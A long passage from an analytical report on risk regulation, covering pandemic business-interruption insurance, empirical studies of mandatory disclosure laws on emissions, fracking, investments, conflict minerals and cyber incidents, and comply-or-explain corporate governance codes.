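When Covid-19 closed American businesses in 2020, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, surveyed insurers about nearly eight million commercial policies that included business interruption cover. It found that 83 percent excluded viruses or pandemics and 98 percent required physical loss. The exclusion therefore settled most claims before anyone went to court. Businesses still brought more than 2,000 lawsuits, and insurers won the great majority. They often won without relying on the exclusion, because most judges held that a virus does not physically damage a building. North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed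 in a 2024 case about restaurants whose policies had no virus exclusion.

Claims would have accumulated across so many policies at once that insurers could not have paid them all. Their American trade association estimated that firms with fewer than 100 employees were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month, while premiums for all the relevant property cover were about $6 billion a month. The association was lobbying against laws that would have made insurers pay regardless of their exclusions, so it had reason to choose a high figure. But even if the true losses were a tenth of the lower estimate, each month's losses would have exceeded four months of premiums.

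Businesses, their employees and taxpayers bore the losses. Through the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal government lent about $800 billion to employers and later forgave most of the loans. Congress never passed a bill, modelled on the terrorism Act, that would have required insurers to offer pandemic cover and the government to share the losses.

Virus exclusions were less common in Britain. Most small firms' policies covered interruption only after physical damage, but many others had extensions for infectious disease or for orders that closed the premises. Insurers denied that these extensions covered a national lockdown. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat customers, brought a court case on customers' behalf over a sample of policies from eight insurers, and the Supreme Court decided it in January 2021. The regulator estimated that about 370,000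 policyholders might be affected.

The hardest question was what had caused the loss. A typical clause covered business interruption from an outbreak of a listed disease within 25 miles of the premises. Insurers argued that local cases had made no difference, because the government would have closed a restaurant even if nobody within 25 miles had been ill. The judges replied that the same was true of any single case, and that the government had acted because of all the cases together. They held that each case was an equal cause of the lockdown, so one case inside the radius was enough to trigger cover. Insurers paid more than £1 billion on such claims.

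A British restaurant with a vague disease clause could therefore receive a payment when an American one with a clear exclusion did not. But a regulator had to sue on behalf of the British customers, who waited almost a year for the judgment, and many restaurants with only basic cover got nothing.

Insurers quickly began excluding infectious disease from their policies. The Lloyd's Market Association published exclusions in the spring of 2020, and reinsurers pressed for similar ones at the January 2021 renewals. Few ordinary property policies now cover a pandemic.

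### What the cases have in common

| | Earthquake, California | Year 2000, US | Terrorism, US | Viruses, US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What institutions had to do | Offer cover with home policies | Disclose readiness (listed companies only) | Offer cover with commercial policies | Nothing |
| Could insurers refuse? | Only by leaving home insurance | Yes, and most did | Only by leaving the line of business | Yes, and most US insurers did |
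| Timing | Nine years before Northridge | Seventeen months before the date | Fourteen months after the attacks | US exclusion fourteen years before Covid-19 |
| Who paid | Insurers and uninsured owners in 1994 | Companies, for repairs | Mostly reinsurers in 2001 | Businesses and taxpayers; insurers on some UK policies |
| Who takes extreme losses now | The Authority, up to its funds | Not applicable | Federal government, up to a cap | Nobody in advance |
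| Cover since | On sale; 15% of homeowners' policies in 2025 | Excluded | On sale; about 60% of larger companies | Mostly excluded |

Clear policy wording settled who would pay, but it did not keep cover available. American insurers with virus exclusions had far less to argue about than British insurers with vague disease clauses, and GTE's lawsuit concerned older policies. Where insurers were free to refuse, they refused to cover the year-2000 fault and viruses, and most property insurers at Lloyd's later refused to cover cyber losses under the affirm-or-exclude rule. Cover stayed on sale for earthquakes and terrorism, where a must-offer rule limited insurers' ability to refuse and others took on the extreme losses.

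California shows that both parts matter. From 1985 to 1996 it had only the must-offer rule, which worked only until the first large earthquake. Insurers then tried to leave the whole home-insurance market, and the Authority ended the crisis by taking the earthquake risk off their books.

But the same case weakens the pattern, because most households went without earthquake cover even though it stayed on sale. Terrorism cover sells better for reasons that have little to do with the duty to offer it. It is cheap, partly because taxpayers back it without charge, whereas the Authority must buy its reinsurance and recover the full cost from customers. Lenders also ask for terrorism cover. California has resisted similar pressure over earthquake cover. When the mortgage company Freddie Mac tried in the mid-1990s to require it for some blocks of flats, the legislature passed a law to slow it down,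 and Freddie Mac gave up. The law that governs the Authority even allows for its closure if the big mortgage companies impose such a requirement. The duty to offer cover, backed by a capped, self-financed fund, has left about 85 percent of homeowners' policies without earthquake cover. Those homeowners will bear most of the damage from the next earthquake like Northridge, unless the government pays.

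None of the cases gives much support to the idea that stating a position makes people safer. Companies repaired their computers, but they may have done so because they had a deadline and no insurance. Californians bolted down their houses after an earthquake, which may itself have prompted them to act.

These four famous cases are too few and too different to establish a general rule. A search for must-offer laws on risks that never became news might find some that worked without attracting attention or some that had no effect. Terrorism had a federal backstop, cheap cover and lenders who insisted on it, and one such case can't show which of these kept cover in place. Politics may also explain both the rule and the result, since Congress acted for property owners and banks in 2002 but did not pass the pandemic bill, when the possible losses were many times larger. A government may be willing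 to share extreme losses only when they are small enough for private insurers to carry the rest. If so, the pattern in the table partly reflects which risks were insurable to begin with.

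## Measured effects of mandatory risk disclosure

Disclosure laws allow a cleaner test than those four cases. Thresholds and borders limited which firms had to comply with laws on carbon emissions, gas wells and investment portfolios. Economists have used similar firms that were not covered to estimate what the covered firms would have done without the law.

### How a law becomes an experiment

In a natural experiment, a law or an accident of timing decides who gets the treatment, rather than a researcher. Researchers then compare the two groups as in the earlier example of exclusions, but usually in percentages. Suppose a law makes large factories publish their emissions, and their average emissions fall from 100,000 tons a year to 88,000. Over the same years, average emissions at similar factories not covered by the law fall from 100,000 tons to 95,000. If the covered factories had followed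 the same trend, they would also have emitted 95,000 tons, so the estimated effect of the law is a cut of 7.4 percent (1 − 88,000 ÷ 95,000).

Most studies make this comparison with a regression of the form

ln(emissions) = firm effect + year effect + β × (bound by the law, and after it took effect).

The firm effect absorbs a firm's permanent characteristics, such as its industry. The year effect absorbs anything that affects all firms in a given year, such as a recession. β then measures the change specific to bound firms after the law, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. In the example, β is −0.077.

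The estimate is right only if the bound and unbound firms would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but even if they were, that is reassuring rather than proof that they would have stayed parallel. Governments that worry about a problem also tend to adopt several measures at once, and the effect of a new tax that fell only on the bound firms would look like an effect of disclosure.

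Comparing plants that must report with plants that need not can also overstate a law's effect, because companies can shift activity to the exempt plants. Suppose a company has one plant of each kind, each emitting 100 tons, and it shifts 10 tons of emissions from the first to the second. Total emissions are still 200 tons, but comparing 90 tons with 110 gives an apparent cut of 18 percent.

### Carbon figures in British annual reports

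Since October 2013, listed British companies have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity such as sales. The law does not require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the European Union from 2009 to 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others. Their gross margins did not change significantly, so the cuts do not seem to have cost them much.

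The data are unusually good. They come from the EU's emissions trading system, in which outside auditors verify each plant's figures, and the method of measurement stayed the same before and after the law. A company therefore could not have produced the fall in emissions just by changing what it wrote in its annual report. The law also revealed no new information, because anyone could already look up each plant's emissions and add them up by owner. It only required the total to appear in a document that investors read.

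Britain also began charging power producers extra for their emissions in 2013, so the researchers excluded power plants. They left out Ireland because it had adopted its own emissions rule. They could not separate the effect of disclosing carbon emissions from that of other environmental reporting duties in the same law, and they had no data on plants outside Europe, where companies might have moved production. All 24 companies bound by the law are British, so the estimate attributes to the law anything else that affected British manufacturers' emissions after 2013. A slowdown alone would not explain the whole drop, however, because emissions also fell relative to sales.

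Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated the effect of the same law at about 16 percent. They relied on figures that companies had volunteered and on estimates by data firms, and self-reported emissions can be unreliable. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, studied 480 climate controversies and found that the companies involved under-reported their emissions for the next four years. Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, reports that large American companies often revise their past figures, usually upwards. The 8 percent estimate is safer because it comes from audited data.

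Research on American mines shows a similar result for worker safety. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed mining companies to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the mine-safety regulator already published them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) estimates that citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at these companies' mines, relative to mines whose owners did not file such reports.

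### The American emissions register

Since 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required about 8,000 facilities to measure and report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. The usual reporting threshold is 25,000 tons a year. The agency publishes each facility's figures, but the program does not limit emissions.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American industrial facilities with Canadian ones, many of which had published their emissions for years. The study excluded power plants. American facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the EPA first published the data in January 2012. After publication, the American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to those of the Canadian facilities.

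The preparation claim assumes that an institution made to examine a risk will then act on it, but Tomar found no significant fall in American emissions when facilities started to measure them and report them privately to the regulator, without publishing the figures. The emissions figures for 2008 and 2009 are statistical reconstructions, so the study could have missed a small effect.

Once the figures were public, managers seem to have used them to compare themselves with rivals. The spread of emissions within an industry fell by 20 to 31 percent. Facilities that the published data showed to be more carbon-intensive than their peers later cut their emissions more. This pattern disappeared when Tomar ranked facilities using newer data that managers could not yet have seen. Cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure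 from investors, customers or the general public.

The facilities do not seem to have moved their emissions abroad. The reductions were concentrated in industries such as cement and glass, whose products are heavy or fragile and hard to make far from the customer. Emissions per unit of output also fell by about 7 percent, although that estimate was not statistically significant once Tomar added all the control variables. Cheap American shale gas is another possible explanation, because gas emits less carbon than coal or oil. Tomar controlled for regional gas prices, but the sample covers only two years after publication and nine tenths of it is American.

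*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants in the emissions register with plants outside it from 2004 to 2018. Reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by about 7 percent relative to the others. Reporting plants owned by S&P 500 companies cut by about 11 percent more than that, which suggests that shareholders mattered in this industry.

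Cheap gas is a more serious problem. Coal and oil plants that had to report became much more likely to switch fuel, but gas had become cheap over the same years. Yang and colleagues reply that the reporting threshold is arbitrary, so a coal plant just above it had no other reason to behave differently from one just below it. This argument would be strong if they had compared only plants near the threshold, but they compared all plants, and a large coal station may respond to gas prices differently from a small oil-fired generator.

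They also looked for the kind of shift in the two-plant example. Companies with a reporting plant did not lower their average emission rate. At their smaller plants that did not report, emission rates rose by an estimated 25 to 56 percent relative to plants of companies with nothing in the register. In the later journal version, Yang and colleagues conclude that owners moved emissions between plants to lower the figure they disclosed.

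The leakage is a reason for caution about reporting thresholds, but it probably doesn't prove that the register achieved nothing. The average plant in the sample generated 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. A 7 percent cut is about 130 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which saves roughly 78,000 metric tons a year at a plant of that size. A plant outside the register generally emits less than 25,000 tons a year, so even a large percentage rise at a few such plants could hardly cancel the cut at one plant of average size. The company-level result may owe more to its small comparison group, since 93 percent of the observations are of companies with at least one reporting plant. When the researchers dropped the non-reporting plants of reporting companies, which removes the risk of double counting, the estimated cut was still 6.4 percent.

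Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies under the register reduced their carbon intensity more than other companies did, but did not reduce their absolute emissions more.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to repeal most of the register, which would exempt more than two thirds of the facilities, according to the website Resilience. The repeal was still a proposal when Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues published *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* in July 2026. Repeal would give researchers a chance to study what happens when a mandate ends, but it would also remove much of the data they would need.

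### Fracking and river water

Fracking companies pump fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas, and large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater come back up. Starting in about 2010, many American states made operators publish the location of each new well, who ran it and which chemicals it used. The states adopted these rules at different times, so researchers can compare areas that already had a rule with areas that didn't yet have one.

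In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) found that concentrations of four salts common in fracking wastewater fell by 9 to 14 percent in rivers and streams after disclosure rules took effect. The drop was statistically significant for three of the four salts. They combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water quality measurements taken between 2006 and 2019, and compared drainage areas that had fracking with nearby ones that had none.

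This design guards against more errors than the carbon studies do. Water monitors measured the outcome, so operators could not improve it by reporting selectively. Pollutants unrelated to fracking did not fall, and neither did salts in areas with only conventional wells, which the rules did not cover. Salt levels normally spike between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a well brings up most wastewater, and those spikes shrank by 22 percent. Operators also had fewer spills. They drilled slightly fewer new wells, but those wells produced as much as before, so most of the improvement came from more careful work.

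States also tightened other rules on wastewater and drilling in these years, and the result held when the researchers controlled for those changes. It could still reflect something they did not measure, such as better equipment spreading faster in states where the public was already worried.

The study's evidence on the mechanism is the most detailed in this literature. Local news coverage of fracking's environmental harm increased after the rules, as did protests and the number of volunteers at local campaign groups. Salt levels in the water fell more in counties that had a local newspaper or an environmental group. Such counties differ in other ways, but it is hard to see why having a newspaper would be associated with cleaner water only after a disclosure rule unless people were using the disclosures. From the published lists of chemicals, local people could learn where the wells were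 and who to complain to, but not how much each well polluted.

### When the institution sells the risk

Article 173 of France's 2015 energy law required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report their exposure to climate risk and their contribution to limiting climate change, starting in January 2016. Institutions that did not comply had to explain why, and each could choose its own method of measurement.

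Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021, *Showing off cleaner hands*) used a confidential central-bank database of all securities held by investors in the euro area. The French disclosure law exempted banks, and no other euro-area country had a similar law, so they could compare French institutional investors with both French banks and financial institutions abroad. This controls for shocks that hit all of France or all insurers. Their estimated coefficient of −0.496 implies that investors subject to the law held 39 percent less in fossil fuel companies than they otherwise would have. On holdings of about €71 billion at the end of 2015, that is about €28 billion.

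French investors' cuts in fossil fuel holdings were several times larger than any cut in emissions, which is unsurprising because selling a coal share takes far less effort than rebuilding a furnace. Investors cut their holdings about twice as much for coal and unconventional fuels as for ordinary oil and gas. The cuts were also 3.5 times as large for companies based outside the euro area as for those inside it, so French investors largely kept their holdings in euro-area companies.

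When one investor sells a share, another buys it. Mésonnier and Nguyen did not trace the buyers, and the €28 billion is a gap between actual and expected holdings, not a total of recorded sales. Financial institutions across the euro area increased their fossil fuel holdings from €377 billion in 2013 to €488 billion in 2019, at market prices. If some of them bought what the French sold, the comparison counts the same securities twice, as with the two plants above. The effect on the fossil fuel companies was probably small in any case, because €28 billion is about 0.6 percent of the €4.9 trillion of their securities in the market. The law seems to have shifted exposure between investors more than it changed the total.

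French investors changed their portfolios, although their disclosures gave readers little to compare. An official review found that only half of the 48 largest institutions had published at least some information on every required topic. Even without an agreed carbon metric, however, an outsider could identify a coal company in a portfolio.

Companies can also sell physical sources of risk. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied sales of polluting American plants. Companies under environmental pressure sold plants to owners under less pressure, often firms they already did business with. The plants polluted as much after the sale as before, but the sellers' environmental ratings improved and their compliance costs fell.

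No new mandate prompted these sales, so they are direct evidence of the effects of public pressure and only indirect evidence of the effects of a disclosure law. The case also offers some support for mandates, because the researchers could follow the pollution thanks to a 1986 federal law that requires plants to report toxic releases regardless of who owns them. If the law had applied only to listed companies, a plant sold to a private buyer would no longer have had to report its releases, and the seller's figures would have shown an improvement.

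### Conflict minerals

The Dodd-Frank Act also required listed companies to find out whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, and to report the result. Armed groups in eastern Congo were getting part of their income from mines. The Act did not ban buying these minerals, but tracing ore from thousands of small mines through traders and smelters is expensive, and buying it elsewhere is cheap.

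Buyers began to avoid eastern Congo before companies had to report. Congress passed the Act in July 2010, the SEC wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first reported in 2014. By the spring of 2011, many smelters had stopped taking ore without proof of origin, which almost no ore from eastern Congo had. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that two thirds of the companies that filed in 2014 could not determine where their minerals came from.

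Researchers disagree about how the law affected people living near the mines. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) found that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, where families had lost income. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) estimated that battles increased by 44 percent and looting by 51 percent in territories with an average number of gold mines. The Enough Project, an American group that had campaigned for the law, reported in 2014 that armed groups and soldiers had left two thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in its survey.

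These findings can all be true, because gold is easy to smuggle and hard to trace, so armed men who lost the tin trade had reason to move to gold or to rob civilians. It is less certain that the American law caused these changes. Congo's president banned small-scale mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, just as buyers were starting to withdraw, and the war in the region had its own causes. The Enough Project's survey had no comparable count from before the law.

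A US federal appeals court has limited how far such rules can go. In 2014, and again in 2015, it struck down an SEC requirement that some companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", because the requirement compelled companies to condemn themselves in words the government had chosen. Companies still had to investigate and report.

### Warnings in annual reports

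The most widespread American rule on risk disclosure requires prose, whereas the mandates described so far required something that a reader could count or locate. Since the end of 2005, listed companies have had to include a risk factors section in their annual reports, and the SEC tells them to avoid listing risks that any company could face.

Mandatory risk-factor sections give investors some information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, and that investors took notice. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how specific the text was by counting names, places, dates and amounts as a share of all words. "Our systems may suffer attacks" scores zero, while "In March an intruder reached the billing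 system of our Ohio plant, which brings in 20 percent of our sales" scores much higher. When a company filed a more specific section, its share price moved more and analysts judged its risk more accurately.

*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, and that a few topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of the increase. The reports also became more repetitive and contained more boilerplate. Readers seem to have adjusted, since *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that investors reacted less to newly added risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis than before it.

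Incentives explain much of this. As in the year-2000 filings, warnings offer some protection in court, and adding one takes almost no effort. Deleting a warning is risky because the danger it described might then occur. In 2020 the SEC required companies to summarize any risk section longer than 15 pages and to move generic risks to the end under their own heading. The change made boilerplate easier for readers to skip, but companies can still add it with little effort.

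Because companies mostly repeat their risk disclosures from year to year, changes in the wording can be informative. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's report with its previous one. Companies that changed their wording had lower stock returns over the following months, especially when they had changed the risk factors. Prices barely moved on the day of filing because most investors missed the changes, even though the reports were public.

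All these studies measure what companies write and how investors respond. The research on risk factors provides little evidence on whether a company that must describe a danger does anything to reduce it.

Enforcement has concentrated on companies that warn of an event as a possibility when it has already happened. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing the risk of intrusion as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. Such cases are hard to win in court. A judge threw out most of the SEC's claims against the software company SolarWinds in July 2024, including those about the company's risk-factor disclosures, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

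### The four-day rule on computer attacks

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must also describe each year how their managers and directors oversee cyber risk. Most companies had to comply with the incident reporting requirement from December 2023.

The SEC's deadline for disclosing a material cyber incident runs from the date the company decides the incident is material, so a company can gain time by deciding slowly, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay. At first, some companies instead used the heading for material incidents to report ones they had not yet assessed or did not consider material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to report these under a different heading so that investors could tell which incidents were material. The law firm Paul Hastings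 reviewed the first year of filings and found that fewer than one in ten described a material effect on the company.

In November 2023, before the SEC's duty to disclose cyberattacks took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the agency that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported the gang's attack. A disclosure duty can thus unintentionally add to the pressure on victims to pay a ransom.

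Nobody can yet say whether the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule has made companies harder to attack. It covered almost all listed companies within six months, leaving no similar listed companies to compare them with. Private companies that must report stolen personal data under state laws might serve as a comparison, but only for that kind of attack. In May 2025 a group of banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the four-day reporting requirement, arguing that it exposes victims while an attack is still under way.

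The SEC's climate rule would have offered another test, but companies have never had to comply with it. The rule, which the commission adopted in March 2024, would have required companies to report climate risks and larger companies to report material emissions as well. The commission suspended it a month later, after opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025. That September the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again.

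### When disclosure changed behaviour

The mandates differ in what readers could do with the information and in how easily institutions could avoid the subject.

| Mandate | What outsiders could compare | Who could act on it | Easiest way out | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK carbon reports | Tons of emissions per company | Investors, customers, staff | Move production outside Europe | Emissions about 8% lower |
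| US emissions register | Tons per facility, often per process | Rival plants, legislators, shareholders | Use plants below the threshold | 7–8% lower at reporting plants; company totals disputed |
| State fracking rules | Location, operator and chemicals of each well | Local newspapers, campaigners | Drill elsewhere | Salts in rivers 9–14% lower |
| France's Article 173 | Little in the reports, but fossil fuel holdings are easy to recognise | Campaigners, savers | Sell the securities | Holdings 39% lower, buyers unknown |
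| Conflict minerals rule | Very little, since most companies could not trace the ore | Campaigners, customers | Buy from other countries | Buyers left; effects on residents disputed |
| US risk-factor sections | Prose | Investors, courts | Add a general warning | Longer reports; conduct hardly studied |

Comparable numbers were published wherever emissions fell, but they are not always necessary. Gas well operators polluted less even though they published no pollution figures. Their disclosures identified each well, and people in a nearby village care about the well beside them. Numbers matter more when the harm is spread so thinly, as with carbon, that no particular neighbour has a reason to complain.

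Disclosure can have an effect even if the public doesn't read it. In Tomar's study, rival factories used the data, although the law was not written for them. A disclosure that only lawyers read, such as a long list of risk factors, gives the company a reason to protect itself in court but little reason to do anything else.

The best explanation for why some mandates moved risk without reducing it is that institutions could easily shift it elsewhere. Cement works and gas wells stayed where they were and their operators made them cleaner, while institutions changed their portfolios and mineral contracts, which were easier to alter. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) reaches the same result in theory. In its model, a firm can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier, and disclosure rules are fragmented, so mandatory emissions reporting causes some emissions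 to move elsewhere. However, *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (Tan, Luo and Su) found across countries that emissions in companies' supply chains also fell, which counts against simple offshoring, although supply-chain figures are usually estimates.

A company can also evade the purpose of a disclosure rule by shifting its attention. Jiang, Kang and colleagues suggest that requiring companies to report on selected social and environmental topics leads them to favour conspicuous problems over slower-developing ones that nobody asks about.

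An affirm-or-exclude rule lets insurers avoid a risk by excluding it from coverage. On this evidence, such a rule would probably work more like Article 173 than like the fracking rules. An insurer can drop a risk from its policies almost as easily as a fund can sell a share. The factory owner is then left with the risk, as the unknown buyer is when a fund sells.

Unlike most emerging risks, emissions and river salts also yield a figure every year whether or not anything goes wrong, so a reader can see an improvement. A factory that has never had a fire caused by malware will report no such fires both before and after it separates its networks. A mandate for such a risk would have to require companies to report their precautions, such as whether staff have run the furnace by hand in the past year. The year-2000 readiness reports came closest to this, but everyone would find out on a fixed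 date whether the answers were true.

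## Comply-or-explain codes: what companies write

A comply-or-explain code requires companies to follow its rules or publicly explain why they don't, so they have to report their precautions. These reports matter most for dangers that rarely cause losses.

### From Cadbury to the statute book

In May 1991 the London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which now maintains the British code, set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury because they were worried about the quality of company accounts. Two scandals broke while the committee was working. The bank BCCI collapsed that July, and after the publisher Robert Maxwell died in November, investigators found that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds.

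The Cadbury Committee's *The Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) recommended that no single person hold unchecked power at the top of a company and that most outside directors be independent of its managers. The committee preferred a voluntary code to a statute because it expected boards to follow the letter of a legal minimum rather than its spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies ignored the code.

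The drafters only set the norm. Listing rules require a company to publish a statement, and investors decide whether its reasons are good enough. Investors who aren't satisfied can vote against the directors or sell their shares. Complying is the easier answer, as excluding was at Lloyd's, because a company can claim full compliance in one sentence but has to justify a departure.

Germany and the Netherlands wrote the duty into statute. Since 2002 German law has required the boards of listed companies to declare every year which recommendations of the national code they do not follow, and since 2009 they have also had to say why. In a 2009 case about Deutsche Bank, the Federal Court of Justice held that shareholders could overturn the annual vote approving directors' conduct if the declaration was wrong on an important point. Dutch companies have had a similar statutory duty since 2004, under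 the Tabaksblat Code. A committee appointed by the government monitors what they write. In 2006 an EU directive extended the duty to listed companies in all member states.

These laws made it riskier for companies to misstate their compliance, but did not make them give better reasons for not complying. A 2007 study by Akkermans and colleagues found that many companies offered only general arguments that would fit any firm. The laws also did not make companies accept recommendations they disliked. Germany's code called for companies to publish each executive's pay, but many large companies declined, so in 2005 parliament made publication compulsory unless shareholders waived it by a three-quarters majority.

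The UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 sets no norm for the steps companies should take against slavery. It requires a business with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its operations and supply chains, or a statement that it has taken none. Either statement complies, and a company that has taken no steps does not have to explain why. A statement that it has taken none is unusually clear but embarrassing to publish. The Act suggests topics without requiring any of them, so a company can avoid the embarrassment by describing a policy and a training session.

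### How many companies depart

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) follows 245 large non-financial companies under the Combined Code, which replaced the Cadbury code in 1998, and checks eight of its provisions. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) covers the reports of Britain's 350 largest listed companies, excluding investment trusts, in the first year of two later versions of the code. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives counts from samples of 100 companies, and the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) adds the newest count.

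| Who counted | Version of the code | Period | Companies departing from at least one provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcot and colleagues | 1998 | 1998–99 | Over 90% |
| Arcot and colleagues | 1998 | 2003–04 | 44% |
| Shrives and Brennan | 2003 | 2004–05 | 75% |
| Shrives and Brennan | 2010 | 2011–12 | 47% |
| FRC | 2018 | 2022 review | 73% |
| FRC | 2018 | 2025 review | 25% |
| FRC | 2024 | 2026 review | 39% |

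The rows are not strictly comparable, because the samples differ and Arcot and colleagues checked only eight provisions. But departures fall as companies get used to a set of provisions, and they were much more common after the 2003 and 2018 revisions, which set stricter standards. For example, between 1998 and 2004 the share of companies that limited directors' contracts to a year's notice rose from 35 to 80 percent, and the share with a named senior independent director rose from 57 to 92 percent. Cadbury's code had contained neither norm in that form.

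These figures can't separate the code's effect from that of investors, who were pressing for some of the same changes. Compliance with an older norm on audit committee independence barely changed in those six years.

A single provision can also have a large effect on the total. *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, attributes the total's steep fall in 2024 mainly to companies bringing executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff.

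The rise to 39 in 2026 is harder to interpret. If the true rate had not changed, two random samples of 100 would differ by that much about three times in a hundred. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and length of service and the yearly review of the board's performance, all familiar subjects. Companies may therefore have become more willing to admit departures, as the FRC had been urging them to, or the new sample may have contained more companies with unusual boards.

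### What the explanations contain

Arcot and colleagues classed each explanation as specific if it cited checkable facts about the company, general if it did not, and missing if the company gave no reason. Companies gave no reason for 17 percent of departures, although the code required one. Out of every hundred decisions about a provision, companies complied in roughly ninety, departed without a reason in two, departed with a general reason in six and departed with a specific reason in two.

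In 2002 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific reason for keeping two-year notice periods. It said it competed for executives worldwide and needed long contracts, with clauses against joining a rival, to protect its intellectual property. Reuters was less specific in 1999, when it had no senior independent director because its board thought one "unnecessary at present". The researchers did not judge whether a reason made business sense, so their count of good explanations is generous. For example, GlaxoSmithKline's executives benefited from the long contracts that the company defended.

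Companies seldom improved their explanations, and most repeated the same one each year until they switched to full compliance. When a company stopped complying with a provision it had once followed, it usually gave no reason. Only one such company in the sample gave a specific reason that was more than temporary. The journal version, by Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), also reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations.

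Shrives and Brennan found little progress by 2012. The share of companies without a specific explanation rose from 55 to 60 percent, and about a quarter gave an inadequate explanation or none. The average explanation grew from 74 to 87 words, but 12 percent of companies still used fewer than 30. The 100 largest companies did better than the next 250, whose explanations became less specific. The companies still non-compliant in 2012 may have been the more stubborn ones, so the percentages do not prove that any individual company got worse.

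The researchers also ran 32 explanations for combining the posts of chairman and chief executive through plagiarism software. Companies had borrowed wording from the code, but the software did not show them copying each other's reasons. Most of the boilerplate was vague prose that each company had written itself. No auditor objected to any of it, though auditors were required to check only nine provisions and not to assess the reasons.

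In 2025 the FRC offered examples of weak and strong explanations for skipping an outside review of the board, which companies should commission at least every three years. In the weak one, the company mentions an anonymous questionnaire and calls it sufficient. In the strong one, the company explains that an outside review was due in 2021, but the board postponed it year after year because so many directors were changing, and held internal reviews with outside help instead. These details show readers that the board has put off the review for several years, and they make a poor reason easier to recognise.

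### Whether investors read the reasons

Comply-or-explain codes depend on investors judging the reasons companies give for departing from them. Arcot and colleagues found that shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons for departing earned about 5 percent a year more than shares in companies that departed with general reasons or none. The gap exceeded 12 percent after the researchers matched companies by size and by the ratio of book value to market value. Companies that complied did not earn significantly more than the full group of companies that departed.

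The researchers infer that poor explanations reveal poor governance and that investors had not noticed, since attentive investors would have bid up the first group's shares and removed the gap. A gap of 12 percent a year is hard to attribute to how annual reports are written. The period includes the technology boom and crash, the researchers did not adjust for momentum (the tendency of rising shares to keep rising), and few companies both depart from the code and explain badly.

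The evidence that investors respond to share-price performance is more persuasive. *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) studied companies among London's 100 largest that repeatedly departed from the code, and found an apparent link between a company's share price and investors' tolerance of its departures. The sample was necessarily small, but the supermarket chain Morrison fits the same pattern. Its 2004 report admitted that it had no outside directors, no audit committee and no formal pay committee, and gave little reason beyond the directors' own vigilance. Investors did not press the matter while profits grew. Then Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and in July 2004 issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more followed, and the shares fell almost 40 percent behind the market in a year. By September 2005 the board had five outside directors.

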